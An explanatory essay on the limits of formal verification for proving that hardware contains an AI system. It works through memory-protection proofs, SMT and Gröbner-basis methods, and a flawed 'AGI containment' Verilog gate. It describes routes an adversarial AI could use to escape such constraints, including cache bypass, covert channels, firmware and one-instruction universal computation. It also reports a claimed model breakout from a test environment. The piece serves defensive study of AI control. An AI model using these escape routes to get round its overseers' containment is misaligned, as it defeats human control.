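# Can formal verification prove that a hardware constraint contains an AI system?

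## What a proof of containment would have to show

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a description of a circuit or program meets a written requirement. Chip designers routinely use it to catch errors before a chip is manufactured. Some researchers now propose using it for the harder task of showing that a device contains a capable AI system, whatever that system tries to do. Containment here means that every effect the system has on the world falls within a stated set of permitted effects.

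Lampson (1973) described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives private data to a stranger's program and doesn't want any of it to reach the program's owner. Lampson wanted a method that would confine any program, including one written to escape. The obvious routes for a leak were files and messages, but a program could also encode data in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine while a cooperating program measured the changes in speed. Lampson thought the number of such routes was finite, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list them all in even a moderately complex system.

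### A processor that must not write outside its region

In a much smaller problem, a processor runs an AI program and must prevent it from writing to memory outside the region from address lo to address hi. The operating system and the software that monitors the AI program are stored outside that region, so a write there could do a lot of harm.

Real processors have a mechanism for this. On RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, it is called physical memory protection. Registers hold each region's limits and its permissions for reading, writing and executing, and a circuit checks each memory access against those registers. In *Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection*, Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022) proved that the checking circuit in Rocket Chip, an open-source RISC-V processor, follows the rules in the RISC-V manual.

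A proof of containment needs a specification, a formula that states what the design must do. For the memory region, it could be that whenever the circuit permits a write of n bytes starting at address a, lo ≤ a and a + n − 1 ≤ hi, where lo and hi are the region's first and last addresses. The second inequality rules out writes that run past the end of the region, such as an eight-byte write that starts on its last byte. Cheang and colleagues wrote a longer specification because the RISC-V rules are more complex. When several regions cover an address, the lowest-numbered one determines access. An ordinary program cannot access an address that no region covers. Firmware running in "machine mode", the most privileged level, ignores a region's permission bits unless the region has been locked, so an unlocked region would do little to contain an AI program running in machine mode.

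The proof also needs a design model, a mathematical description of the hardware. Here a translation tool produced the model from 48 lines of Chisel, the language Rocket Chip's designers used to write the circuit. The model is 1,125 lines of Uclid5, a verification language.

A proof would also have to address the boundary, the set of points an AI system's effects must pass through for the constraint to govern them. The checking circuit is one such point, and it governs only the writes that reach it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) use "effect exclusivity" to mean that no effect bypasses the boundary. Their theorem about software for AI agents assumes this condition without proving it.

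A threat model is the stated list of what an adversary can do, see and touch. Under a reasonable one for the memory region, the AI program could issue any instructions in any order at the ordinary privilege level, but could not alter the supply voltage or open the case. Whoever writes the list decides what to leave off, and the proof does not cover those omissions.

The last of these terms, the trusted base, means everything that must work as assumed for the proof's conclusion to hold for the real system. For Rocket Chip's checker, it is fairly large and includes the translation tool, the proof software, the firmware that fills in the registers, and the circuits that convert a program's addresses into physical ones. The conversion circuits are a worry because the processor keeps recent conversions in a small cache, and Cheang and colleagues point out that an access whose address is already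 in the cache may bypass the rule. Software therefore needs to empty the cache every time it changes the regions. If it doesn't, a forbidden write can go through even though the checker is correct.

### The form of a verification result

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure. A verifier takes in a description of the system, a description of its environment and the property to check, and it answers yes or no. With a no it typically supplies a counterexample, a concrete run of the design that violates the property. Some tools attach a certificate to a yes, a record of the reasoning that a small independent program can check. The result then has this form:

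*Under assumptions A, design model M satisfies specification S.*

A proof for the memory region would have to show that the circuit as translated permits no write outside the region if the firmware has put lo and hi in the registers and the program runs without machine-mode privilege.

A proof's assumptions are easily left out when people describe its result. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* discusses this problem in the case of Viper, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence designed for safety-critical uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. Her proof assumed that nobody reset the chip partway through an instruction and that its time-out mechanism never fired. Such conditions are explicit in the formal theorem, as the "if" part of an implication, but advertising can easily omit them, and manufacturers were already marketing Viper as a verified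 chip.

Testing can prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs and every one is tried. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, makes this point about a remark in Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). The remark, that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain, is therefore a little too strong. But there can be far too many inputs to try. A circuit that compares one 64-bit address with two 64-bit bounds has 2^192 of them, about 6 × 10^57, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need roughly 2 × 10^41 years. The proof of Rocket Chip's checker took about 41 seconds on an ordinary Intel processor, because the software analyzed a formula covering all the inputs instead of trying them one at a time.

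Containment has to last for a whole run of the machine, though, and a run has no fixed length. The requirements that suit this best are safety properties, in a technical sense that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, set out. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states. A requirement P is a safety property if every run that violates P has some finite opening stretch after which no continuation could put things right. In symbols, with σ for a run and σ[i] for its first i states:

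*if σ violates P, then there is an i such that σ[i] followed by any β also violates P.*

"No write ever lands outside the region" fits the definition of a safety property, because a bad write happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo the violation. "Every request eventually gets an answer" does not fit, because the answer may still come however long the program has waited. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of requirement a liveness property. A safety property can be proved by an invariance argument, which shows that the processor starts in a good state and that no single step leads from a good state to a bad one. The conclusion then covers runs of every length. A safety property also gives a circuit a definite step at which to block a bad write.

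AI researchers generally use "safety" in a much broader sense. A processor would satisfy the write rule if it never switched on, and it could also satisfy the rule for years while running something dangerous.

### Three steps to containment

Suppose the verifier has answered yes. Three things must hold before that answer amounts to containment:

1. The design meets its specification.
2. The physical device behaves as the design model describes.
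3. The specification captures containment, so that a device which obeys the formula really does keep the AI system's effects within the permitted set.

The proof methods in common use start from formulas and reach conclusions only about formulas. One method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about bit-vectors, integers, arrays and the like has a solution. Rocket Chip's checker used an SMT solver called Z3. Another method uses a Gröbner basis, a set of polynomials chosen so that division shows whether one equation follows from others. It is useful for arithmetic circuits such as multipliers.

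Meeting the specification is itself hard. RISC-V requires that locking a memory region also locks its start address until the next reboot. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) reports a formal check that found a violation of this rule in Rocket Chip, where privileged software could move the start of a locked region without a reboot. The later proof by Cheang and colleagues could not have exposed this fault, because it takes the register contents as given and establishes only that the right permissions follow from them. That remains true even if software has improperly rewritten the registers. Calling their result "verified memory protection" would therefore mislead readers who didn't know which module they had verified.

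Proof cannot establish the other two steps, as Cohn argued in a section of her paper titled "Chips and Intentions Cannot be Verified". A proof relates a model of the chip to a model of what its designers wanted. People can observe and measure a device, and they can state an intention in a formal language, but no proof can confirm that either description is accurate. She cited the Viper project, which found errors in both the top-level specification and a more detailed description of the processor. The manufactured chips appeared to have none of these errors, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from different design documents. That mismatch was harmless, but the proof also could not have revealed a faulty chip whose description was sound.

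The third step is where verifying a constraint on an AI system differs most from ordinary chip verification. The write rule limits only where the program writes, not what it reads, how long it takes, or what it writes inside its own region. If other software collects text from that region and sends it out as email, the AI system can write a fraudulent message there without breaking the rule. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the difference between traditional software, whose correctness is relative to a fixed and known machine, and AI systems, which act in surroundings that their designers know only in part.

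In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending the proof to the AI system's effects on its surroundings. Their approach needs a world model that describes those effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to connect the two. The world model would have to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, including too much rather than too little where possible. Moon and Varshney guarantee only what can be stated about actions at the boundary, such as whether the system opened a network connection, and exclude truthfulness and deception. Their narrower guarantees are easier to prove, but they can't rule out a fraudulent email unless the system is forbidden to send email.

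### From a written design to a chip

Engineers first describe the circuit in a hardware description language, such as Verilog or Chisel. They write this description at the register-transfer level, which means they define the circuit's registers and how their values change at each clock tick. A synthesis program converts the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other programs then position every gate and wire to produce the layout, a set of geometric shapes for each layer of the chip. The factory prints those shapes in silicon and metal.

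People usually make their proofs near the top of this path, where the description is still small and its parts have names, such as "address" and "privilege mode", that a specification can refer to. Cheang and colleagues, for example, started from an intermediate form of the Chisel text, well before any layout existed.

A proof about one level of a design does not cover the details added at lower levels. Viper's designers described it at several levels, and the most concrete one that Cohn worked on divided the processor into blocks such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit. It left out transistors, gate layout, electrical effects and timing, where in her view unsuspected errors seemed particularly likely. Errors could also enter when translating between two descriptions of the same level. The designers had supplied the block description partly as a diagram, and Cohn swapped the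 names of two lines when she translated it into logic. She derived plausible-looking results from the flawed version and found the mistake rather late, through an inspection she called unsystematic.

### Why hardware, and why an adversary is different

A hardware constraint is attractive because software running above it cannot rewrite it. A rule stored in a program is data in memory, and whoever gains control of that memory can change the rule. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) notes that, under RISC-V, nobody can modify a locked memory-protection entry without resetting the system. Moon and Varshney compare hardware memory protection to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity when active control fails. In both cases, the safeguard does not depend on the restrained system behaving well. Tegmark and Omohundro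 go further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), proposing hardware that could not run any program lacking a proof of compliance.

Because a chip's circuits are permanent, correcting an error in them can mean manufacturing the chip again. A processor's checking circuit is fixed, but it enforces whatever limits the firmware wrote to the registers before locking them.

A proof of containment would also have to hold against an AI system that tries to get out, so a low rate of random failure is not good enough. Engineers have sound methods for random faults. If each of two detectors misses a dangerous input at most once in a thousand cases, and the misses are independent, both miss together at most once in a million. That figure means very little against an adversary that searches for an input that defeats both detectors, because once it finds one, it can send that input every time. A checker that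 failed for a single 64-bit address would probably never fail by accident in the life of the machine, but it would fail on the first attempt by a program that knew the address. Dalrymple and colleagues give a milder example from practice, in which OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months and users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

Tegmark and Omohundro draw the strongest conclusion from this. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. This is right for a fixed, fully described design, but it doesn't follow that a design is unsafe because nobody has found a proof. Plenty of designs are presumably sound without anyone having proved it. The argument also applies only to what the description includes. If the description covers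 only the checker, an adversary could instead target the address cache, the firmware that sets the registers, or the program that mails text from the permitted region.

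## An instruction gate checked with an SMT solver

Someone asked on the public mailing list of Trusted Firmware, an open-source project that writes low-level software for Arm processors, whether formal methods can prove "AGI containment" (containment of artificial general intelligence) for a small circuit. They named SMT solvers and Gröbner bases as the methods. The circuit, about a dozen lines of Verilog, compares each 64-bit instruction passing through a chip with a constant. If the two differ, a one-bit output goes to 1, which should trigger a physical lock. If they match, the output goes to 0 and the instruction proceeds.

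A solver can check properties of a circuit this small almost instantly, so a lack of computing power does not explain any questions that remain.

### The gate as posted

The constant in the posted code is `64'h783A_B026_M2_3_LISA`. The IEEE's *Standard for Verilog* (2005) allows only the digits 0 to 9, the letters a to f, underscores, and a few symbols for unknown or disconnected values in a hexadecimal number. The constant contains M, L, I and S, so a compiler should reject the file. A comment in the code calls it conceptual, so it seems fair to substitute a legal, nonzero constant H.

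The comparison is `inst_stream ^ SOVEREIGN_HASH !== 64'b0`. The symbol `^` is exclusive or, which gives 0 in every bit where its two inputs agree, and `!==` means "is not identical to". The intention was presumably to combine the instruction with the constant and then ask whether anything was left over. But the standard ranks `!==` above `^`, so Verilog groups the expression as

`inst_stream ^ (SOVEREIGN_HASH !== 64'b0)`

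Since H is not zero, the part in parentheses is the single bit 1. Verilog pads that bit with zeros to 64 bits, so the whole expression becomes the exclusive or of the instruction with the number 1. This is zero only when the instruction equals 1, so the gate opens only for that instruction, for any nonzero H.

A pair of parentheses would fix that, but the circuit's timing is also wrong. The check runs at `posedge inst_stream`, where `posedge` means a rising edge, a change from 0 to 1. Engineers normally use `posedge` with a one-bit clock. *Timing Statements*, a Verilog reference page, explains that for a longer value, only the lowest bit counts. Suppose the words 0, 1 and 7 arrive in that order. The step from 0 to 1 raises the lowest bit, so the circuit checks the word 1 and opens the gate. The number 7 is 111 in binary, so the lowest bit stays at 1. Without a rising edge, the circuit doesn't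 check 7, which passes through the open gate.

Simulators have not always followed the lowest-bit rule. Sharp (2009), in *Re: Verilog Std Ambiguity*, told a standards committee that an older simulator, Verilog-XL, checked whether the whole value changed from zero to nonzero. The same three words also get through under that rule, because 1 and 7 are both nonzero.

The lowest-bit rule has worse consequences than one stray word. A rising edge always ends on an odd number, so the circuit never checks even words. If a program sends 1 as the first odd word after every run of even words, the gate stays open forever, and the program can send anything in between. Adding the missing parentheses wouldn't fix the design either. The posted constant ends in A, the hexadecimal digit for ten, so any legal constant with that ending is even. The gate would then compare an even constant only with odd words,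 so it would lock at the first check and never open again.

Some tools would catch this early. Sigasi's *Vector as edge event expression* describes a code checker that flags such a use of `posedge` as a probable typing error. According to *Synthesize simple edge-triggered*, the documentation for a formal tool's Verilog translator, clocks must be one-bit signals, so that tool would not accept the gate as posted.

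### A repaired gate and its proof

A working version needs a real clock. It must also store each instruction with its verdict, so that the chip releases the same instruction the circuit checked.

```verilog
module gate (input clk, input rst, input [63:0] inst,
             output reg pass, output reg [63:0] word);
  parameter [63:0] K = 64'h13;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) begin
      pass <= 1'b0;
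      word <= 64'b0;
    end else begin
      pass <= (inst == K);
      word <= inst;
    end
endmodule
```

K is the one approved instruction, and its value makes no difference to the proof. At each clock tick the circuit copies the incoming instruction into `word` and records in `pass` whether it equals K. The rest of the chip may act on `word` only when `pass` is 1. The specification, P, is then:

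*if pass = 1, then word = K.*

P is a safety property, so an invariance argument can prove it:

- *Start.* After a reset, pass is 0, so P holds.
- *Step.* Take any state in which P holds and any incoming instruction. If the reset signal is on, pass becomes 0 and P holds. If it is off, pass becomes 1 only when inst = K, and in that case word becomes K as well. P holds again.

This is one-step induction. Here the second step doesn't use the assumption that P held before, because the new values depend only on the inputs. This is unusually convenient, and it isn't true of slightly more complicated designs.

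The proof places no condition on `inst`, which may be any of the 2^64 possible words at each tick, in any order. This is the arbitrary-output assumption, which verification tools call "havoc". Because the AI system may emit any value, the proof does not depend on the system's knowledge or goals, and a smarter system has no better chance of getting a different word past this circuit as written.

### How the solver reaches its answer

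A person can check that proof by eye, and an SMT solver can do the same job for circuits too complex for a person to check. The solver looks for a solution to a formula, so to prove that P always holds, the user gives it the negation of P and it searches for a case in which P fails. If the negation has no solution, P is true in every case, as *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* (2023) explains.

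For the induction step, the negated question is whether some instruction leads to `pass` = 1 and `word` ≠ K. This example uses two-bit words so that the calculation fits on a page, and K is 10 in binary. The bits of the incoming instruction are b1 and b0, and p is the new value of `pass`. The new `word` has the same bits as the instruction, so it needs no variables of its own.

The solver next translates the bit-vector comparison into clauses. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", at least one of which must be true. In the clauses below, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

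1. ¬p ∨ b1
2. ¬p ∨ ¬b0
3. p ∨ ¬b1 ∨ b0
4. p
5. ¬b1 ∨ b0

The first three clauses describe the circuit and together make p true exactly when the instruction is 10. Clauses 4 and 5 negate the specification by requiring that the gate pass the instruction and that the instruction not be 10.

The solver starts with clause 4, which forces p to be true. With p true, clause 1 forces b1 to be true and clause 2 forces b0 to be false. Those values violate clause 5. Each value was forced, so no assignment satisfies all the clauses, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves the induction step for two-bit words.

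For harder formulas, the solver has to guess a value for some variable, follow the consequences, and back up when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also identify which guesses caused the contradiction and add a clause that rules out that combination, and a single short clause can eliminate an enormous number of cases.

For the posted comparison, the solver returns "satisfiable". In the two-bit version, this comparison makes p true exactly when the instruction is 01, so the first three clauses become ¬p ∨ ¬b1, ¬p ∨ b0 and p ∨ b1 ∨ ¬b0. Clause 4 again makes p true, which forces b1 to be false and b0 to be true. This time the assignment also satisfies clause 5, so the solver returns it as a counterexample in which the word 01 passes although the approved word is 10. The counterexample would show even someone who had never read the precedence table that something was wrong with the comparison.

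At full width the repaired gate needs 65 variables and 67 clauses, and the chain of forced values is just as direct.

The translation into clauses suits fixed-width values. For other kinds of data, such as unbounded integers or strings, the solver has specialized components that apply the relevant rules. The search engine selects a combination of conditions, and these components check whether they can all hold at once. The sets of rules are the "theories" in SMT, which stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".

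### Runs of several steps

The timing fault in the posted gate doesn't show up in a single step, because one word has to open the gate before another can follow it. Bounded model checking handles such cases by making a copy of the circuit's variables for each clock tick and asking for a run that goes wrong. If I describes the starting state, T links each state to the next, and P is the specification, the formula for k steps is

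*I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))*

where ∧ means "and". Any solution is a run of at most k steps that breaks the specification.

Suppose the posted gate, with its parentheses corrected and the constant 5, starts locked with the word 0 at its input. The specification requires the input word to be 5 whenever the gate is open. A search of one step finds no violation, but a search of two steps finds one, such as the sequence 0, 5, 7.

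An "unsatisfiable" result from bounded model checking means only that nothing goes wrong within k steps. A gate could have a 40-bit counter that switches the check off when it fills up. At a billion ticks a second, this would happen after about 18 minutes, but reaching it would take over a trillion steps, and no solver could handle a formula with that many copies of the circuit. One-step induction exposes the fault immediately, because the step fails from the state in which the counter is about to fill.

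Induction has the opposite weakness, because it can raise a false alarm about a state that the design never reaches. Suppose an engineer adds a stage to the repaired gate, so that the verdict and the word spend one tick in a first pair of registers before they move to `pass` and `word`. The design is still correct. But the induction step now allows a starting state in which `pass` is 0, so P holds, while the first stage contains a wrong word marked as approved. One tick later that word comes out with `pass` at 1, violating P. The circuit never reaches that starting state, because it never marks a wrong word as approved, but P alone doesn't exclude it.

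K-induction solves this by looking further back. The solver checks that P holds in the first k states of every run, and then that any k consecutive good states lead to another good one. With k = 2, the step includes the tick on which the first stage received its contents. Those contents came from the comparison, so the word and the mark must agree, and the false alarm disappears. The engineer could also keep one-step induction and prove a stronger statement, adding the missing fact that any word marked as approved in the first stage equals K.

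The stronger statement is often the only practical choice. If the first stage can pause and hold its contents, the circuit can stay in the impossible state for any number of ticks before the property fails, so plain k-induction fails for every k. Requiring all the states in the sequence to be different would rule out this waiting and guarantee an eventual answer for a finite circuit, but the necessary k can be astronomically large. In practice, somebody has to find the missing facts about the design, and on a large design this can take far longer than running the solver.

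Size also causes trouble because each register bit doubles the number of conceivable states, and each further step adds another copy of the circuit to the formula. Solvers handle the clauses produced by comparisons and additions fairly well, but they handle those produced by multiplication badly, so people use algebraic methods and certificates for multipliers.

A proof of containment must also account for everything around the design, including firmware. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* applied six program analyzers, some of them based on bounded model checking, to the firmware that Intel's TDX technology uses to isolate virtual machines. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* reports that the researchers derived 418 verification tasks from 22 interface functions. They used the unmodified production code, but each task needed a "harness", extra code that sets up the starting state and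 specifies the requirement. They also had to model the hardware that the firmware interacts with. They first let the model behave more freely than the real hardware does, then restricted it only where this caused false alarms. These tasks cover selected functions of one firmware module, not a whole computer.

### An address check that wraps around

A gate that approves a single word is not much use as a constraint. A more useful circuit checks where a program writes. Suppose addresses are 8 bits long, so that they run from 0x00 to 0xFF in hexadecimal (0 to 255), and a program may write only to the region that starts at 0x40 and ends just before 0x80. A write has a starting address, addr, and a length in bytes, len. A natural test is:

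*addr ≥ 0x40 and addr + len ≤ 0x80*

A solver searching for a write that passes this test but touches a byte outside the region could return addr = 0xF0 and len = 0x20. The true sum is 0x110, which needs nine bits. Verilog does arithmetic on n-bit values modulo 2^n, so an 8-bit adder drops the top bit and gives 0x10. That is less than 0x80, so the write passes. It covers 0xF0 to 0xFF and then, if the address wraps in the same way, 0x00 to 0x0F, so all 32 bytes are outside the region.

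The test accepts 24,768 of the 65,536 combinations of address and length, and 22,623 of the accepted combinations are violations. A test suite made up of short writes at ordinary addresses could still easily miss the fault.

Whether the fault exists can depend on which of two forms the engineer uses for the constant, though a reviewer could reasonably regard them as identical. Verilog widens the operands of a comparison to match the longest. If the engineer writes the limit as `8'h80`, an 8-bit number, the sum has 8 bits and wraps. If the engineer writes plain `128`, which Verilog treats as having at least 32 bits, the sum has room for its top bit and the test is correct.

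The usual repair is to avoid the sum:

*addr ≥ 0x40 and addr ≤ 0x80 and len ≤ 0x80 − addr*

Because addr is at most 0x80, the subtraction cannot go below zero, so its 8-bit result is the true difference. The third condition then gives addr + len ≤ 0x80 in ordinary arithmetic. The first byte of the write is at 0x40 or above, and the last, at addr + len − 1, is at most 0x7F, so every byte is inside the region. Conversely, any write that starts at 0x40 or above and satisfies addr + len ≤ 0x80 in ordinary arithmetic meets all three conditions, so the test doesn't refuse legitimate writes.

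The middle condition looks redundant, so somebody tidying the code might remove it. Without it, addr = 0xF0 makes the subtraction wrap to 0x90. A length of 0x20 is less than that, so the gate accepts the original counterexample again.

A solver can confirm the repaired test automatically, as long as the specification uses wider arithmetic than the circuit. With nine bits, the sum never wraps. If the engineer writes the specification in 8-bit arithmetic too, the sum wraps the same way in the specification and the faulty circuit, so the solver finds no difference between them. The rule for the memory region in the first section, a + n − 1 ≤ hi, is correct for ordinary integers but has the same flaw if someone copies it into a 64-bit specification.

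Mistakes of this kind occur in real software. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, used Z3 to look for them in several widely used programs. In F Prime, a framework for spacecraft software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one function checks that a stack holds at least twice a given size before reading from it. If the size is 0x80000001, doubling it in 32 bits gives 2, the check succeeds, and the program reads memory outside the stack. In another of Blain's examples, a program allocates memory for n items of 16 bytes each. Z3 finds a value of n for which the product wraps and the allocation is too small. When Blain adds the condition that n is at most 2^28 − 1, Z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

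Blain wrote the paper after Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had broken out of a test environment. Some secondary accounts suggested that Mythos escaped through an arithmetic overflow, but Blain treats this as unverified, and Anthropic had not described the fault. The paper is better evidence that such faults exist in infrastructure code than that one of them let Mythos out. Its formulas cover only small extracts from the programs. A check elsewhere in the program could block the bad value, so someone still needs to confirm a "satisfiable" result against the real code.

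### When "unsatisfiable" is wrong or empty

If the solver wrongly answers "satisfiable", the user can easily catch the error by trying the counterexample on the design and seeing whether it fails. A solver that wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" is called unsound, and this error is more dangerous because the answer looks exactly like a proof.

Solvers do sometimes give wrong answers. In 2020 Winterer, Zhang and Su described a year of testing two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, with automatically altered formulas. The developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, of which 184 were soundness bugs. In the same year Mansur and colleagues reported 29 previously unknown critical bugs from a similar test of seven solvers. Developers have since fixed many of these bugs, and those found with deliberately strange formulas may seldom affect ordinary work. But solvers keep changing, and somebody might have a reason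 to attack a proof of containment.

*Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* describes a way to avoid trusting the solver: the solver produces a certificate of its proof, and a separate program checks it. A solver can have a few hundred thousand lines of heavily optimized code, and verifying all of it would be an enormous job, repeated for every new version. A checker can have just a few thousand lines, because it doesn't need to search for a proof.

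For the two-bit gate, the certificate would have four steps:

- From clauses 4 and 1, derive b1.
- From clauses 4 and 2, derive ¬b0.
- From b1 and clause 5, derive b0.
- From b0 and ¬b0, derive a contradiction.

The checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It must also reject any proof that is circular or relies on an assumption nobody supplied. If a bug makes the solver wrongly return "unsatisfiable", either the solver will fail to produce a certificate or the checker will find the bad step.

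Producing certificates for a full SMT solver took a lot of work. In cvc5, the successor to CVC4, the developers had to add proof recording to 34 passes that simplify a formula before the search starts. Certificates are already in commercial use. Amazon Web Services uses cvc5 to produce evidence that its systems comply with payment-card security rules, and an outside auditor agreed to accept the output of solvers whose proofs it can audit.

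The trusted base still includes the checker, its list of permitted rules, and the program that translated the Verilog into a formula. If that program grouped the posted comparison the way the Verilog's author presumably intended, the formula would describe a different circuit. The solver could prove that formula and the certificate would be valid, but the real gate would still open for the word 1.

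A correct "unsatisfiable" can also be useless as evidence. One of Blain's examples concerns wolfSSL, an encryption library in which a calculation could overflow a signed 32-bit number. Blain reported the problem and the developers merged a fix. To confirm that the fix works, Blain asks Z3 whether the new 32-bit result can exceed 0xFFFFFFFF. No 32-bit number can, so the answer would be "unsatisfiable" whatever the code did. The fix may well be right, but this query is no evidence for it. Blain also calls the bare answer a certificate, although it contains no reasoning to check. A sensible precaution against empty proofs is to break the design on purpose and check that the proof then fails.

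### What the gate's theorem leaves open

The repaired gate meets its specification, and with a certificate there is very little reason to doubt it. The request was for a mathematical proof of a larger claim, that a "physical-layer-enforced constraint" contains an AGI.

Much of that constraint is not in the Verilog. The message describes instructions that travel from the transistors up to the chip's second layer of metal wiring, undergo a "physical bias check" there and return only if they pass. A register-transfer description does not include metal layers or bias voltages, so a proof about it cannot cover them. The code mentions a 7.83 Hz resonance only in a comment, which has no effect on the circuit. The output that should trigger the lock is a single wire, and the module does not show what it connects to. Like Rocket Chip's checker, the gate checks only what reaches it, so the theorem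 would hold even if the processor fetched some instructions by another path.

Even if every instruction did go through the gate, limiting a processor to one approved instruction would not necessarily limit what it computes. Consider an instruction that takes three numbers a, b and c from memory and does the following:

*subtract the contents of address a from the contents of address b and store the result at b; if the result is not positive, continue from address c; otherwise continue with the next three numbers.*

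A computer can run on this instruction alone. To add the contents of a to b, for example, it uses a spare location Z that contains 0. It subtracts a from Z, then Z from b, then Z from itself, with c chosen each time so that the next instruction runs either way. If a contains 3 and b contains 5, Z becomes −3, b becomes 5 − (−3) = 8, and Z returns to 0. Subtracting Z from itself also gives an unconditional jump, because the result is always 0 and the machine continues from address c. Repeated addition in a loop gives multiplication. A programmer can combine these operations to build any program that any computer can run, given enough memory.

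Now suppose K is the code for this instruction, and a, b and c reach the processor as data. The gate receives the same approved word at every step. Its theorem holds, yet the processor can run any program, including an AI system, though very slowly. If the 64-bit word also contained a, b and c, the gate would permit only one fixed subtraction, and the machine could do nothing useful. A practical gate would have to approve many words, and a small set of ordinary instructions for arithmetic, memory access and branching is enough to write any program.

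Inspecting the whole program instead of one word at a time has a different problem, since no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. The address check avoids both problems because it doesn't require analyzing the program. If every write by the one-instruction computer had to pass the repaired test, the machine could compute anything that fits in its memory and still never change a byte outside 0x40 to 0x7F. Memory protection in real processors works on the same principle.

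## A multiplier checked with Gröbner bases

The mailing-list question also mentioned Gröbner bases, a tool from algebra. Engineers use them to verify arithmetic circuits, especially multipliers, which SMT solvers handle badly. Gröbner bases would add nothing to the proof of the instruction gate, which an SMT solver completes immediately.

In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because five entries were missing from a table used by its division circuit. Intel estimated that only about one random division in nine billion would go wrong, but anyone who knew a bad pair of numbers could produce the error every time, for example by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. Intel set aside $475 million, largely to replace chips. Kaufmann and Berthomieu (2024), in *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs*,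 still cite the bug as a reason to prove arithmetic circuits correct.

### Why SAT solvers struggle with multiplication

A 64-bit multiplier has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. An SMT solver would turn the circuit into clauses, as it did with the gate, and search them with its core engine, a SAT solver. The user could ask it to compare the multiplier with a second one, but somebody must already have proved that one correct. The user could instead ask whether the circuit obeys the laws of arithmetic, such as xy = yx. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2018) cites a 2016 report that no known technique could handle the clauses for this law beyond 16 bits, or those for x(y + z) = xy + xz beyond 12.

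In *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, Liew (2026) describes a recent test on multipliers in which Kissat, a modern SAT solver, did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat, although SAT solvers have improved enormously on other problems.

The solvers may have been searching badly, or there may have been no short proof to find. When a SAT solver answers "unsatisfiable", its steps amount to a proof by resolution, a system in which each step combines two clauses into a third. If the shortest such proof is enormous, a better search won't help. Beame and Liew showed that xy = yx has resolution proofs whose size grows no faster than about n^6 log n, where n is the number of bits. These proofs can still be large, since n^6 alone is about 69 billion for 64 bits, and solvers in later experiments did not find them.

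For (xy)z = x(yz), Liew proved that proofs must grow in size at least as fast as 2 to a power proportional to (n/log n)^(1/4). The fourth root makes this bound grow slowly at first. At 64 bits, (n/log n)^(1/4) is still below 2, so the theorem doesn't rule out a practical proof at the sizes engineers use. The evidence that SAT solvers can't solve these problems at those sizes is still experimental.

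### Gates as polynomials

The algebraic method treats 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers and each gate as a formula:

- NOT a is 1 − a
- a AND b is ab
- a OR b is a + b − ab
- a XOR b is a + b − 2ab

If a and b are both 1, for example, the last formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is the exclusive or of 1 and 1. A signal x can only be 0 or 1, so it satisfies x² − x = 0. This lets a program replace every x² with x.

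The specification is a polynomial too. For a multiplier of two-bit numbers it is

*8s3 + 4s2 + 2s1 + s0 − (2a1 + a0)(2b1 + b0)*

where s3 to s0 are the output bits and the two brackets are the input numbers. The circuit is correct if this polynomial is zero for every input. Nobody has to supply a second multiplier for comparison.

### A two-bit multiplier in full

Long multiplication in binary needs eight gates. Four AND gates multiply single bits:

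- s0 = a0b0
- x = a1b0
- y = a0b1
- z = a1b1

The other four add up the columns, with c as the carry from one column to the next:

- s1 = x + y − 2xy
- c = xy
- s2 = z + c − 2zc
- s3 = zc

The proof starts from the specification and works back from the outputs, replacing each signal with its gate's formula. R stands for the expanded product of the inputs, 4a1b1 + 2a1b0 + 2a0b1 + a0b0.

1. The specification is 8s3 + 4s2 + 2s1 + s0 − R.
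2. Replacing s3 and s2 gives 8zc + 4z + 4c − 8zc + 2s1 + s0 − R. The zc terms cancel, which leaves 4z + 4c + 2s1 + s0 − R.
3. Replacing c and s1 gives 4z + 4xy + 2x + 2y − 4xy + s0 − R. The xy terms cancel, which leaves 4z + 2x + 2y + s0 − R.
4. Replacing z, x, y and s0 gives 4a1b1 + 2a1b0 + 2a0b1 + a0b0 − R, which is 0.

The circuit is therefore correct for all 16 inputs.

Now suppose somebody puts an OR gate where the XOR gate for s2 should be, so that s2 = z + c − zc. In step 2 the zc terms become 8zc − 4zc, and 4zc is left over. Everything else cancels as before. Replacing z and c turns 4zc into 4 · a1b1 · a1b0 · a0b1, and since a1² = a1 and b1² = b1, the remainder is

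*4a1a0b1b0*

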